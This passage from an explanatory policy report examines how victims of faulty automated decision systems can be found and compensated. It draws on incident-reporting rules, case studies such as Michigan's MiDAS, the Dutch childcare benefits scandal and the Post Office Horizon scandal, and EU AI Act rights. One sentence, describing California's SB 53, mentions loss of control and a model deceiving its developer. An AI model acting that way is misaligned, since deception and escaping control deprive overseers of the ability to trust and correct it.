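When the authority receives a report about fundamental rights, it must inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the affected person, who would have to use the Act's separate right to complain. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for areas such as credit and recruitment until December 2027, so Article 73 will probably have little effect on such decisions before then. Even after that, it will not cover most incidents of the kind the databases collect. In an earlier classification of AI Incident Database records, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* placed only 35 percent in the Act's high-risk category.

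### State reporting laws in the United States

The newest American incident-reporting duties, in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would not cover a wrongly refused loan or benefit. Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must notify the state's emergency services office of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The RAISE Act now uses the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

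As first passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law required deployers to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had discriminated against people, but the legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

Someone may find a flaw in an AI system before it injures anyone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting such flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled on the way security researchers report software bugs. An outside researcher would use a standard form to identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Companies would accept these reports through disclosure programmes and promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared centre would pass each report to every company whose product might have the same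 flaw.

The last proposal would be especially valuable for AI decisions, because several banks or councils may use the same product. The rest is harder to apply to them, because anyone can test a chatbot but an outsider can't submit invented claimants to a welfare system. Researchers would first need access to a test version, like the one Stewart proposes for rejected applicants.

### Finding the people behind a report

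A report about one wrong decision should prompt a search for other people harmed by the same fault, but neither the databases nor Article 73 provides for one. Medical regulation has a precedent. The FDA can order manufacturers of certain implants and life-supporting devices to track which patients have them, so that if a pacemaker turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer can notify the patients who have it.

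For AI decisions, the deployer's log could do the same job. Suppose Ana's bank reports that version 3.2 of a matching program attached another woman's default to Ana's file. The authority could alert every lender that used version 3.2. Each lender would search its log for refusals that depended on a matched record, check those records, and write to the people it had wrongly refused. The bank would need to report the product, the version, the dates and a description of the fault, but not the applicant's name, because a reference number would be enough for it to find Ana's file.

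The aviation system would be a poor model for handling identifying details. NASA removes them so that nobody can trace a report back to a pilot. A register of AI decisions could hide the caseworker's identity in the same way, but it would have to keep the reference number, because the search for other victims could not begin without it.

The entry for Incident 1476 names neither the facial recognition product nor the person who ran the search. If that person suggested other innocent people as suspects to other detectives, nobody could use the entry to find those people.

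## How can all the decisions of a faulty system be reopened and its victims compensated?

An institution that has used a faulty system usually has more information about the victims than any outside register. It made the decisions, so it should have the victims' names and reference numbers, and often their bank details. In a look-back review, the institution searches its own past decisions for everyone affected by a known fault, without waiting for complaints. Governments have more often announced a compensation scheme and asked victims to apply.

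### The steps of a look-back review

Suppose a benefits office used a program that matched claimants with employment records and demanded money back from anyone who seemed to have undeclared wages. It sent 50,000 demands, averaging €600 each, before a tribunal found that the program confused people with similar names. A full review would take eight steps:

1. Stop the program, and stop collecting the debts it produced.
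2. Define the fault precisely enough to search for it, by software version, dates and type of record.
3. List everyone exposed to the fault, including people who paid without complaining, moved abroad or died, and save their records from routine deletion.
4. Choose how to find the wrong decisions: rerun them with corrected software, check a random sample, or have staff examine each one.
5. Write to the people affected and tell them what went wrong and what will happen if they do nothing.
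6. Reverse the wrong decisions, and correct any copies that credit bureaus or other agencies hold.
7. Trace later harms. A false debt may have led to a seized tax refund, an expensive loan, missed rent and an eviction.
8. Repay the money taken, then compensate people for the rest.

The fourth step depends heavily on which records the office kept. Rerunning old cases is quick and cheap, but impossible without the original inputs. Individual review is slow, but it can take account of evidence that was never in the file. Checking a random sample shows how big the problem is, but can't identify the victims outside it. If staff check 400 random demands and find 80 wrong ones, the true error rate is probably between 16 and 24 percent.

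### Waiting for claims or reversing everything

Say the rate is exactly 20 percent, so that 10,000 demands were wrong and 40,000 were right. The office opens a claims scheme and 30 percent of the victims use it, well above the 11.5 percent appeal rate in Medicare Advantage. Even if every valid claim succeeds and every invalid one fails, 7,000 people will still have paid, or still be asked to pay, a false debt.

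Cancelling all 50,000 demands would correct every error, but it would release 40,000 people from debts they owed, at a cost of €24 million. The office can do better by looking more closely at the fault. Suppose 12,000 demands relied on records with matching names but different dates of birth, and 9,800 of the errors are among them.

| Approach | Wrong demands left standing | Correct demands cancelled | Valid debt given up |
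|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scheme used by 30% of victims | 7,000 | 0 | €0 |
| Cancel all 50,000 | 0 | 40,000 | €24 million |
| Cancel the 12,000 with mismatched dates of birth | 200 | 2,200 | €1.32 million |

Staff could examine the 12,000 one by one to avoid cancelling valid debts. At two hours each and €60 an hour, that would cost €1.44 million, slightly more than the debts are worth, and the victims would have to wait. For the remaining 38,000 demands, the office still needs a claims route for the last 200 victims and a second random sample to check that there are only about 200. If a sample of 400 contained 20 errors instead of about two, that would mean the office had defined the fault too narrowly.

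A higher error rate strengthens the case for cancelling everything. If 90 percent of the demands had been wrong, the claims scheme would have left 31,500 wrong demands in place, while full cancellation would have wiped out only 5,000 correct ones. The case also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Forgiving a valid €600 debt is a small mistake compared with leaving someone wrongly convicted, but automatic reversal would be reckless if the system had been screening drivers for failing eyesight, because it could put unsafe drivers back on the road.

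### Reviews in Massachusetts, Denmark and Michigan

The largest of these reviews was caused by a chemist's misconduct, not by faulty software. Annie Dookhan, who worked at a state drug laboratory in Boston, had reported results for samples she had not tested and had tampered with others. After her arrest in 2012, the Massachusetts courts spent years dealing with the affected convictions one at a time. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the state's highest court refused to throw out every case at once, but gave prosecutors 90 days to name the convictions they wanted to keep and could prove without her work. They chose to keep only a few hundred, and in April 2017 the court dismissed 21,587 cases.

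Many of those defendants had probably possessed drugs. The court accepted that its method would throw out some correct convictions, and it put the work on the prosecutors. Prosecutors had earlier sent letters inviting defendants to come forward, but few responded. It took until 2022 for the state to agree to pay up to $14 million to refund fines and fees to people whose convictions had been thrown out in this scandal and in a second one at a laboratory in Amherst.

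Denmark began its review in 2019, after police discovered that their software dropped some data when it converted phone companies' records, and that some records placed phones at the wrong masts. Prosecutors set out to check about 10,700 cases going back to 2012. In August they stopped using phone-location evidence in court for two months and released 32 people from pretrial detention. They were right to stop using the evidence first, since every new trial could have added to the cases to check.

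The Danish review led to far fewer overturned convictions than there were in Massachusetts. One explanation is that phone data was usually only part of the evidence, so an error in it did not necessarily make the verdict wrong. The same is true of an AI score that a caseworker considered along with other documents. Rerunning the software can show that the score was wrong, but someone still has to judge whether the decision would have been different with the right score.

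Michigan's case is closest to the benefits office in the example. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which applied fixed rules to find fraud. When a claimant's records differed from an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant had stopped checking. Failure to reply within ten days led to a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

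A federal lawsuit pushed the agency to re-examine its fraud findings. Robert Charette reports the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018). The software had made 40,195 fraud findings on its own, and 85 percent of them were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. The 93 percent error rate that newspapers often quote comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 of the automated findings.

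These are true error rates because the agency reviewed the decisions whether or not anyone had appealed. At these rates, about 44,000 accusations were false. Human involvement seems to have helped, although staff may have handled a different mix of cases. Even so, the process with human involvement wrongly accused people 44 percent of the time, which is too often for it to be an adequate safeguard.

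The agency repaid about $21 million, which did little for people who had already gone bankrupt. A class action over their losses, begun in 2015, went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice before the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. The tax authority paid this benefit in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

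The model only chose whom to check, but a recovery rule that involved no AI made the checks ruinous. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €10,000 a year, the benefit covered €8,000 and she owed the other €2,000. If she could prove payment of only €1,500 of her share, the authority reclaimed the entire €8,000. A proportional rule would have reduced her benefit by 5 percent, or €400. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in instalments.

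Many victims never had a high risk score. Fraud teams also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of all the agencies' clients. A review that covered only people the model had flagged would have missed these families.

Several people noticed the problem early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In August the national ombudsman reported on 232 of these families and also recommended compensation. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, could have ended the all-or-nothing rule but upheld it until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

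Palmen is now the government minister in charge of the recovery operation. Parents had to apply for it by the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 applicants as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government adds 25 percent of the amount a parent wrongly lost to €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted, and raises any total below €30,000 to that amount.

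Each application went through a quick first check and then a full assessment that included the parent's own account. The first check was unreliable. About 14,740 parents, a third of all those recognised, failed it but were recognised after the full assessment.

The operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expected the total to reach €11.6 billion, according to ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Only €1.7 billion of the money spent by then went on the standard compensation. The operation also pays off parents' debts, compensates children and former partners, funds help from local councils and employs the staff who decide the claims.

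Delays have become a second source of grievance. Dutch courts can order an agency to decide by a certain date and fine it for every day it is late. They had set 17,937 such deadlines, and the agency missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that such fines no longer worked as an incentive. The law allows at most 18 weeks to answer an objection, but the independent committee that advises on objections took an average of 21 weeks for its part alone.

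The hardest losses to compensate are those the standard formula doesn't cover, such as a lost house or career. More than 20,000 parents had claimed for these by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 in total. Palmen told parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that the committee that originally assessed these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years. She therefore moved parents to two faster routes. In one, they enter their losses on a government website called MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), which uses fixed amounts for each type of harm. In the other, they tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out a sum from it.

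The website can make an offer within a month, while the foundation takes about three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Four in five parents still choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The foundation was settling about 300 claims a month in September but needed to settle at least 675. The government still aims to finish by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss the target and that each extra year costs around €200 million. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* put the budget at close to €12 billion in October.

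Some later harms cannot be compensated by formula. Child protection services took children away from some of the affected families, and the government had promised to review those decisions. In September, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that it was not doing so for now. A court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, and three members of parliament asked Palmen about that ruling on 3 December (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). If other courts agree, the operation may face a new group of claimants.

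Some people also complain that the scheme has been too generous. The newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without being real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC relied on internal documents and seven people closely involved in the assessments, who said that officials had ignored repeated warnings and that the mistakes had delayed help for people who had suffered.

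Palmen calls this account incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about parents who lost their benefit for supposedly failing to answer letters. Mailing records can show that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. She argues that only a complete reassessment could settle who was a victim, and she refuses to order one because the state promised parents that they could keep the money.

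If NRC is right, nearly half of the recognised parents should not have qualified, and the state gave them at least €600 million, though this is only about 5 percent of the expected total. The more damaging allegation is that handling their claims delayed everyone else's.

### Refunds that students did not have to claim

The Netherlands handled a similar problem much more simply a few years later. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to decide whose address to check. The profile's fixed rules gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational courses and those living near their parents. This sent inspectors disproportionately to students with a migration background.

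In March 2024 the government admitted that this was indirect discrimination and apologised. That November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students the grants it had taken back and the fines it had imposed, or about €6,000 each. They did not have to apply or show that they had lived at the right address.

Some of the students had probably broken the rules, so the refunds undid correct decisions as well as wrong ones. But DUO avoided having to decide who counts as a victim, which the childcare operation has been trying to settle for six years. It treated the way it had selected students as the fault, and that fault was the same for everyone on the list. DUO's files showed who was on the list and how much each person had paid.

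This approach would have returned the money taken from many of the childcare parents sooner, but it could not have made up for all their losses. A refund of €6,000 doesn't compensate a student who dropped out because of the debt, and many of the childcare parents had lost far more than the benefit.

### The Post Office and its accounting software

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that involved no AI. Thousands of subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, had to use it. If Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the subpostmaster had to cover it, and many paid from their savings. The Post Office also prosecuted more than 700 people between 1999 and 2015 for offences such as theft and false accounting.

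English law made these prosecutions easier to win. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. After Parliament repealed this requirement, the courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could say the shortfall was a mistake, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs that might have proved it. In 2025, the government asked for views on changing the presumption.

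The presumption is even harder to defend for a machine learning model. A court that knows an accounting program was working properly can trust its total, but a model makes predictions, and its predictions about some people will be wrong even when it works exactly as its developer intended.

In December 2019 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Four years later, the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions. Some people did not want to return to court, and others had died. In January 2024 a television drama made the scandal a national cause, and that May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Act quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, without anyone having to appeal. Scotland passed its own law.

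The Act clears a group defined by the type of offence, its date and the use of Horizon in the branch, much as the benefits office cancelled every demand with a mismatched date of birth. Ministers accepted that this would clear some guilty people, so anyone who claims compensation under the Act must sign a statement that they did not commit the crime. The Act left out people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, so it could exclude someone because they had tried to clear their name earlier.

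Lawyers reasonably objected to the Act on the grounds that politicians should not overrule courts. A law that quashes convictions in a popular cause could set a precedent for doing the same in an unpopular one. Massachusetts shows that judges can clear a whole category of cases themselves if they are willing to make prosecutors choose which ones to defend.

Several schemes pay compensation, depending on whether a person was convicted, took part in the High Court case against the Post Office, or neither. By 31 July 2026 the schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 people, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The largest, the Horizon Shortfall Scheme, is for people in neither group and had paid £1,026 million of the total.

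The Post Office expected a few hundred applications to the Shortfall Scheme but received 2,417 by the first deadline. It could not afford to pay them all, so it paused the claims. By the time the scheme closed in January 2026, the number of eligible claims had reached 12,463 (Asian Trader, 2026). The Post Office could have anticipated the higher number if it had listed everyone who had paid a shortfall.

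### Who should run the compensation?

The Post Office ran the Shortfall Scheme itself, so subpostmasters had to ask for money from the organisation that had accused them. In *Government compensation schemes* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the British Parliament, looked at this arrangement across seven schemes expected to cost nearly £15 billion. It concluded that trust "collapses" when victims depend on the body that harmed them, and called for an independent body to design and run future schemes.

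The committee's best evidence comes from the compensation scheme for the Windrush generation, people who had come to Britain mostly from the Caribbean and lived there legally but could not prove it. The Home Office ran the scheme, though it had itself denied many of them work or services. It received far fewer claims in the first year than it expected, partly because some victims feared that applying would lead to their deportation. In the committee's survey of claimants, 76 percent had found the process distressing or retraumatising. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, so this percentage is less persuasive than the low number of claims.

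Government departments gave the committee different answers. The Home Office thought that, on balance, the body that caused the harm should be responsible for redress. The Department for Business and Trade admitted that letting the Post Office run the Shortfall Scheme had been a mistake. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy, worried that a single body could not tailor schemes to very different groups of victims, but said it remained open-minded. The government had planned to make a substantive statement about an independent body by summer 2026, but the committee noted in September that it had not.

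The Home Office has a point. An institution has a stronger reason to change if it has to pay for its mistakes and answer to its victims than if it hands the problem to somebody else. The institution also holds the files. But it can pay compensation and supply the files without deciding who gets how much. The best division is for the responsible institution to find and refund the people in its own records straight away, and for an independent body to decide disputed cases and larger losses.

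Independent schemes can still be slow. Dutch parents face longer waits at the foundation than on the government's website, yet they prefer the foundation. Some accept the delay to avoid dealing with the state, although many may simply want to tell their story to a person. Independent schemes can also be poorly designed. An independent authority runs the British scheme for people infected by contaminated blood, but the head of a patients' charity told the committee that victims had no part in designing it.

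Gareth Davies, who leads Britain's public spending watchdog, and Paula Sussex, the ombudsman for public services, write in the National Audit Office's *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails* (2026) that a scheme cannot be a success if the people it was meant to help "cannot or do not access it". By this test, the number of claims paid is a poor measure of success, and those running a scheme have to estimate how many victims exist before they can judge it. Davies and Sussex also want agencies to share information so that victims don't have to prove what the state already knows.

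A look-back review satisfies that test better than a claims scheme, whoever runs it. The Public Accounts Committee goes partway towards such a review by recommending that future schemes contact affected people whose details the authorities already hold, but it does not suggest that the authorities pay them without a claim.

### Fixed sums or individual assessment

Compensation can match each person's loss or give everyone in a group the same amount. Individual assessment sounds fairer, since a subpostmaster who lost £2,000 and one who lost a house did not suffer equally. But it requires evidence that many victims no longer have, as well as lawyers and experts on both sides, and it makes people relive what happened.

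Suppose a faulty system harmed 10,000 people by different amounts. One scheme assesses everyone's losses, at a cost of €3,000 per person. Another offers everyone €5,000 immediately and assesses only those who say they lost more.

| People | Loss each | Compensation if everyone is assessed | Compensation with a €5,000 fixed offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | €1,000 | €6 million | €30 million |
| 3,000 | €5,000 | €15 million | €15 million |
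| 1,000 | €40,000 | €40 million | €40 million |
| Total | | €61 million | €85 million |

The fixed offer overpays 6,000 people by a total of €24 million, but it cuts the cost of assessment from €30 million to €3 million because only the worst affected are assessed. It is therefore slightly cheaper overall, at €88 million against €91 million, and it pays 9,000 people without delay. Assessors can also start on the 1,000 most serious cases at once instead of finding them gradually in a queue of 10,000.

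The assumed cost of €3,000 is not too high. The government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) shows that the Shortfall Scheme had spent £90.6 million on lawyers to run it, or more than £7,000 per eligible claim, not counting the claimants' own legal fees. In the smaller scheme for people whose convictions the courts had overturned, such costs came to 26 percent of the compensation.

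Subpostmasters in the Shortfall Scheme can now take a fixed £75,000 or ask for an assessment, while those whose convictions Parliament quashed can take £600,000. The Department for Business and Trade says fixed offers have sped up payments. The timing is consistent with this, because nearly two-thirds of the payments the Shortfall Scheme made before it closed came in 2025, after the fixed offer became available. The scheme also changed in other ways, so the offers may not be the only cause. Not every claim has been quick, and the longest took 1,395 working days, or more than five years.

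A fixed sum works less well when it is hard to tell who is a victim. The Dutch minimum of €30,000 settled how much most parents would get, but officials still had to investigate almost 70,000 applications to decide who qualified. A large payment also attracts more doubtful applications, and each wrong approval costs more. Fixed sums work best when the institution's own records show who was affected, as DUO's did.

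If the payment is too low, nearly everyone asks for an assessment and the queue returns, but if it is far above most people's losses, the overpayments soon exceed the savings. In the example, raising the offer from €5,000 to €10,000 would add €45 million to the bill without speeding anything up. Fully assessing a random sample of victims before the scheme opens would give the designers a much better idea of how much to offer.

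People under pressure may also accept too little. A subpostmaster with debts might take a fixed £75,000 today over a possible £300,000 in two years, and taking the fixed sum normally ends the claim. In the Netherlands, parents who have tried the website or the foundation can still choose an individual calculation, but they then have to show both how much they lost and that the benefits scandal caused it. Free legal advice before anyone signs would prevent the worst settlements, as would treating the fixed sum as a first payment that people could keep while claiming more.

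## What can an affected person do under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act gives people affected by AI decisions a few rights, including the right to an explanation and the right to complain to a regulator. Using these rights does not by itself reverse a decision or bring compensation. Compensation schemes usually begin after a court or government has recognised a fault that harmed thousands of people, so someone with a single rejection letter has to start alone.

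Suppose Lena applies for an accounting job at a private company in Vienna in March 2028. A screening program that went on sale that January gives her 41 points out of 100, and a recruiter rejects her because the company interviews only people with 60 or more. Lena doesn't know that the program treated her two years of parental leave as unemployment. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment software as a high-risk use, along with software for credit scoring, public benefits and university admissions.

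| Step | Who must act | Deadline in the Act | If they do nothing | The most Lena can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, Article 26(11) | The employer | None | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The knowledge that the employer used a high-risk system |
| Explanation, Article 86 | The employer | None | Whatever penalty national law sets, and Lena can sue for the explanation | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
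| Complaint, Article 85 | The market surveillance authority | None | Nothing | An investigation |
| Access to documents, Article 77 | The same authority, if a body such as an equality commission asks | "Without undue delay" | No penalty for the authority | Evidence, if that body takes an interest in her case |

### Being told about the system

Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. This duty applies regardless of how much the recruiter relied on the score, and it would apply even if Lena had got the job.

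Article 26(11) does not require the company to reveal Lena's score or its reasons in the notice, so a sentence in the job advertisement might be enough. Under a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty, deployers should also mention the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation.

An employer that stays silent risks a fine, although small and mid-sized companies face the lower of the two limits. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, the limit is €600,000. But the employer can be fined only if someone notices the silence. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) see a practical gap when a person suspects that an employer used AI but cannot prove it. They argue that if there are objective signs, such as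 how common the software is in that industry, the employer should have to give some account of how it decided. The Act contains no such rule, so employers would have this duty only if a court accepted the argument.

### Asking for an explanation

Article 86 entitles Lena to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the employer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. She must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She doesn't have to prove discrimination before asking, which is sensible because she may need the explanation to discover it.

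The employer could reply that a human made the decision. Article 86 does not require full automation, but a recital describes it as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner think it is enough that the employer used the system in a way that could significantly influence the result. Lena's case is easy because the recruiter applied a cut-off. It would be harder if the recruiter had read every application before looking at the scores.

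The employer could also argue that the program isn't high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Most commentators think Article 86 then doesn't apply. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree, but add that an employer cannot avoid explaining a high-risk system by claiming it used the system only for something minor. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so most programs that score applicants should qualify.

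Article 86 also does not apply to systems critical to infrastructure such as water or electricity supply, and EU or national law can restrict it in other cases. The most confusing limit is Article 86(3), under which the right exists only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

The main competing right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and concerns solely automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that category widely enough to include a credit score on which a lender relies heavily. The consumer federation BEUC points out in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that Article 86 has lost much of its original importance and mainly adds an account of the AI system's role.

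Lena therefore has a right under the GDPR if the recruiter merely applied the cut-off, and probably under Article 86 if the recruiter gave her application real thought. She can't know which happened until she gets an explanation, so she should ask under both laws at the same time.

### What the explanation has to contain

The company could give Lena a true explanation that doesn't reveal the mistake, just as Ana's bank could do with her. It might tell Lena only that she had limited recent experience and that a recruiter confirmed the result. In a useful letter, the company would also tell her that the program had counted her parental leave as unemployment.

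Simona Demková, a legal scholar at Leiden University, fears that Article 86 will mostly produce uninformative letters. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, she imagines an immigration officer who refuses a travel authorisation after a search in the EU's ETIAS system. The officer could probably satisfy Article 86 by describing the search and saying that a person had checked the result. Neither the traveller nor the officer would know whether the system had profiled the traveller unlawfully.

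Demková attributes this to Article 86 putting the whole duty on the deployer and none on the provider, who knows how the system works. She proposes interpreting the article so that deployers must consult the provider when they cannot explain a result themselves. The Act already requires providers to give deployers instructions that include, where applicable, information for interpreting the system's output. This helps a little, but Lena's employer could not learn from general instructions why her score was 41, so Demková's proposal would still make a difference.

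BEUC wants explanations to cover the specific data the system used and how those data led to the outcome. The Act's recitals support this, since they describe the explanation as a basis for people to exercise their rights. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a poorly validated model. This is harder to justify, because Article 86 covers one decision and an employer using the system may know little about how the provider tested it.

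### If the employer does not answer

BEUC recommends requiring a deployer who refuses an explanation to give reasons within a short, fixed period. Article 86 sets no such period, and the penalty for breaching Article 86 is uncertain. Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for breaches of the provisions it lists. These include the deployer's duties under Article 26, such as the duty to notify Lena, but not Article 86.

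Article 86 is still mandatory. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that Article 99(1) obliges each country to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any breach of the Act, but countries have wide discretion, and a warning might be enough. They argue that if an employer gives neither notice nor an explanation, the authority can fine it for the missing notice and treat the missing explanation as an aggravating factor.

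The rules are stricter for a few companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can fine any breach in those cases, including breaches not listed in Article 99(4). It supervises a deployer only if the deployer also provides the system or belongs to the provider's corporate group. An AI company that screened its own job applicants with its own model could therefore face a large fine for ignoring a request like Lena's, while her actual employer might get a warning.

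Lena can also sue. In Austria she could ask a civil court to order her employer to explain, though the case might take months and get her only an explanation. Someone refused by a public authority may be worse off. Wendehorst and Dorffner warn that under Austrian law an authority's failure to explain is not itself a decision that a person can readily appeal, and that the deadline for challenging the original refusal will usually pass before a separate case about the explanation ends. They urge Austria to create an express remedy.

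Compensation for a missing explanation is even harder to get. The person would have to prove that the deployer breached Article 86, that the breach stopped them from challenging the decision in time, and that the challenge would have succeeded. Unlike the GDPR, the Act has no compensation clause. Wendehorst and Dorffner recommend that national law cover non-material harm such as distress.

### Complaining to the authority

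If the explanation is poor or never comes, Lena can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act can do this, even if the breach did not affect them.

That openness helps campaign groups, but it reflects the procedure's modest purpose. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe Article 85 mainly as a way for authorities to gather information. The authority has no duty to act on Lena's complaint or decide whether her employer treated her lawfully. The final Act omits two protections in the European Parliament's 2023 draft, which would have required the authority to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their complaints, and would have let them go to court over its decision or failure to act.

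Lena's complaint must also concern a breach of the Act. A wrong decision is not necessarily a breach, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not a correct result for every applicant. The company could have bought a properly tested program, notified everyone and trained its recruiters, and still rejected her because of a mistake about her career.

The authority can do a great deal if it chooses to. *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, a policy paper by Sacchetto and Carrer for the Italian groups Hermes Center and The Good Lobby Italia, explains that authorities can demand information, order corrections or have a system withdrawn from the market. They can also act against a system outside the high-risk category if it endangers fundamental rights. Any of these measures might protect the next applicant, but Lena's rejection would stand, because withdrawing the program does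 not oblige the company to interview her.

The division of powers can put a single case under two authorities. If the provider had built Lena's screening program on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office in Brussels would supervise the provider, while the Austrian authority would supervise her employer. The amendment allows the AI Office to use its powers after a complaint under Article 85, but does not require it to. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, it must confirm within four months that it will, or explain why it won't. Lena has no right to such a reply. Any fine the AI Office imposes goes into the EU budget, not to her.

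Sacchetto and Carrer criticise Article 85 for leaving the complaint procedure to each country. They want Italy to adopt a standard procedure modelled on data protection law, in which the authority investigates properly and complainants can appeal its decision. Without such rules, two applicants rejected by the same program in different countries could have their complaints handled very differently.

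### What equality bodies can obtain

An equality body may help Lena more than the market surveillance authority, since her strongest argument is that penalising parental leave discriminates against women. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can access any documents the Act requires companies to create or keep, if they need them for their work. If the documents do not settle whether someone has broken the law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the system.

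For example, an expert might run 1,000 applications through the program twice, once with a gap for parental leave and once without, and compare the scores. An equality body could use the results to support a discrimination claim, and a court could then award Lena compensation under equality law.

Since the 2026 amendment, the rights body has to request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. The European Union says the change is meant to strengthen cooperation. Rights bodies keep any power that other laws give them to question companies directly. Having one contact point could save a small equality body some work, but it also adds a step at which a request can be delayed. The Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the record of Lena's application could be deleted while the rights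 body and the market surveillance authority are still corresponding.

Lena cannot use Article 77 herself and depends on her country having working institutions. Member states had to name their fundamental rights bodies by 2 November 2024. Italy had still not sent the Commission its list when Sacchetto and Carrer wrote their paper.

### Public employers, banks and group claims

Lena would have slightly more protection if she had applied to a public hospital, because Article 27 requires public bodies, but not ordinary private employers, to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The same duty applies to private providers of public services and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe what the organisation will do if the risks it identified occur, including how it will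 handle complaints.

Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to requiring an internal complaint channel. Ana's bank would have to describe one. But the article sets no deadline for answering complaints and does not require an independent reviewer or any power to change a decision, so a bank could technically comply by describing only a mailbox. Article 27, like Article 86, is missing from the list in Article 99(4).

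Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce through representative actions, in which they sue on behalf of many consumers. If a bank systematically ignored requests for explanations, a consumer association could ask a court to stop the practice. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the association could also demand the missing explanations as a form of redress. The association could seek money for the customers only if another law entitled them to it.

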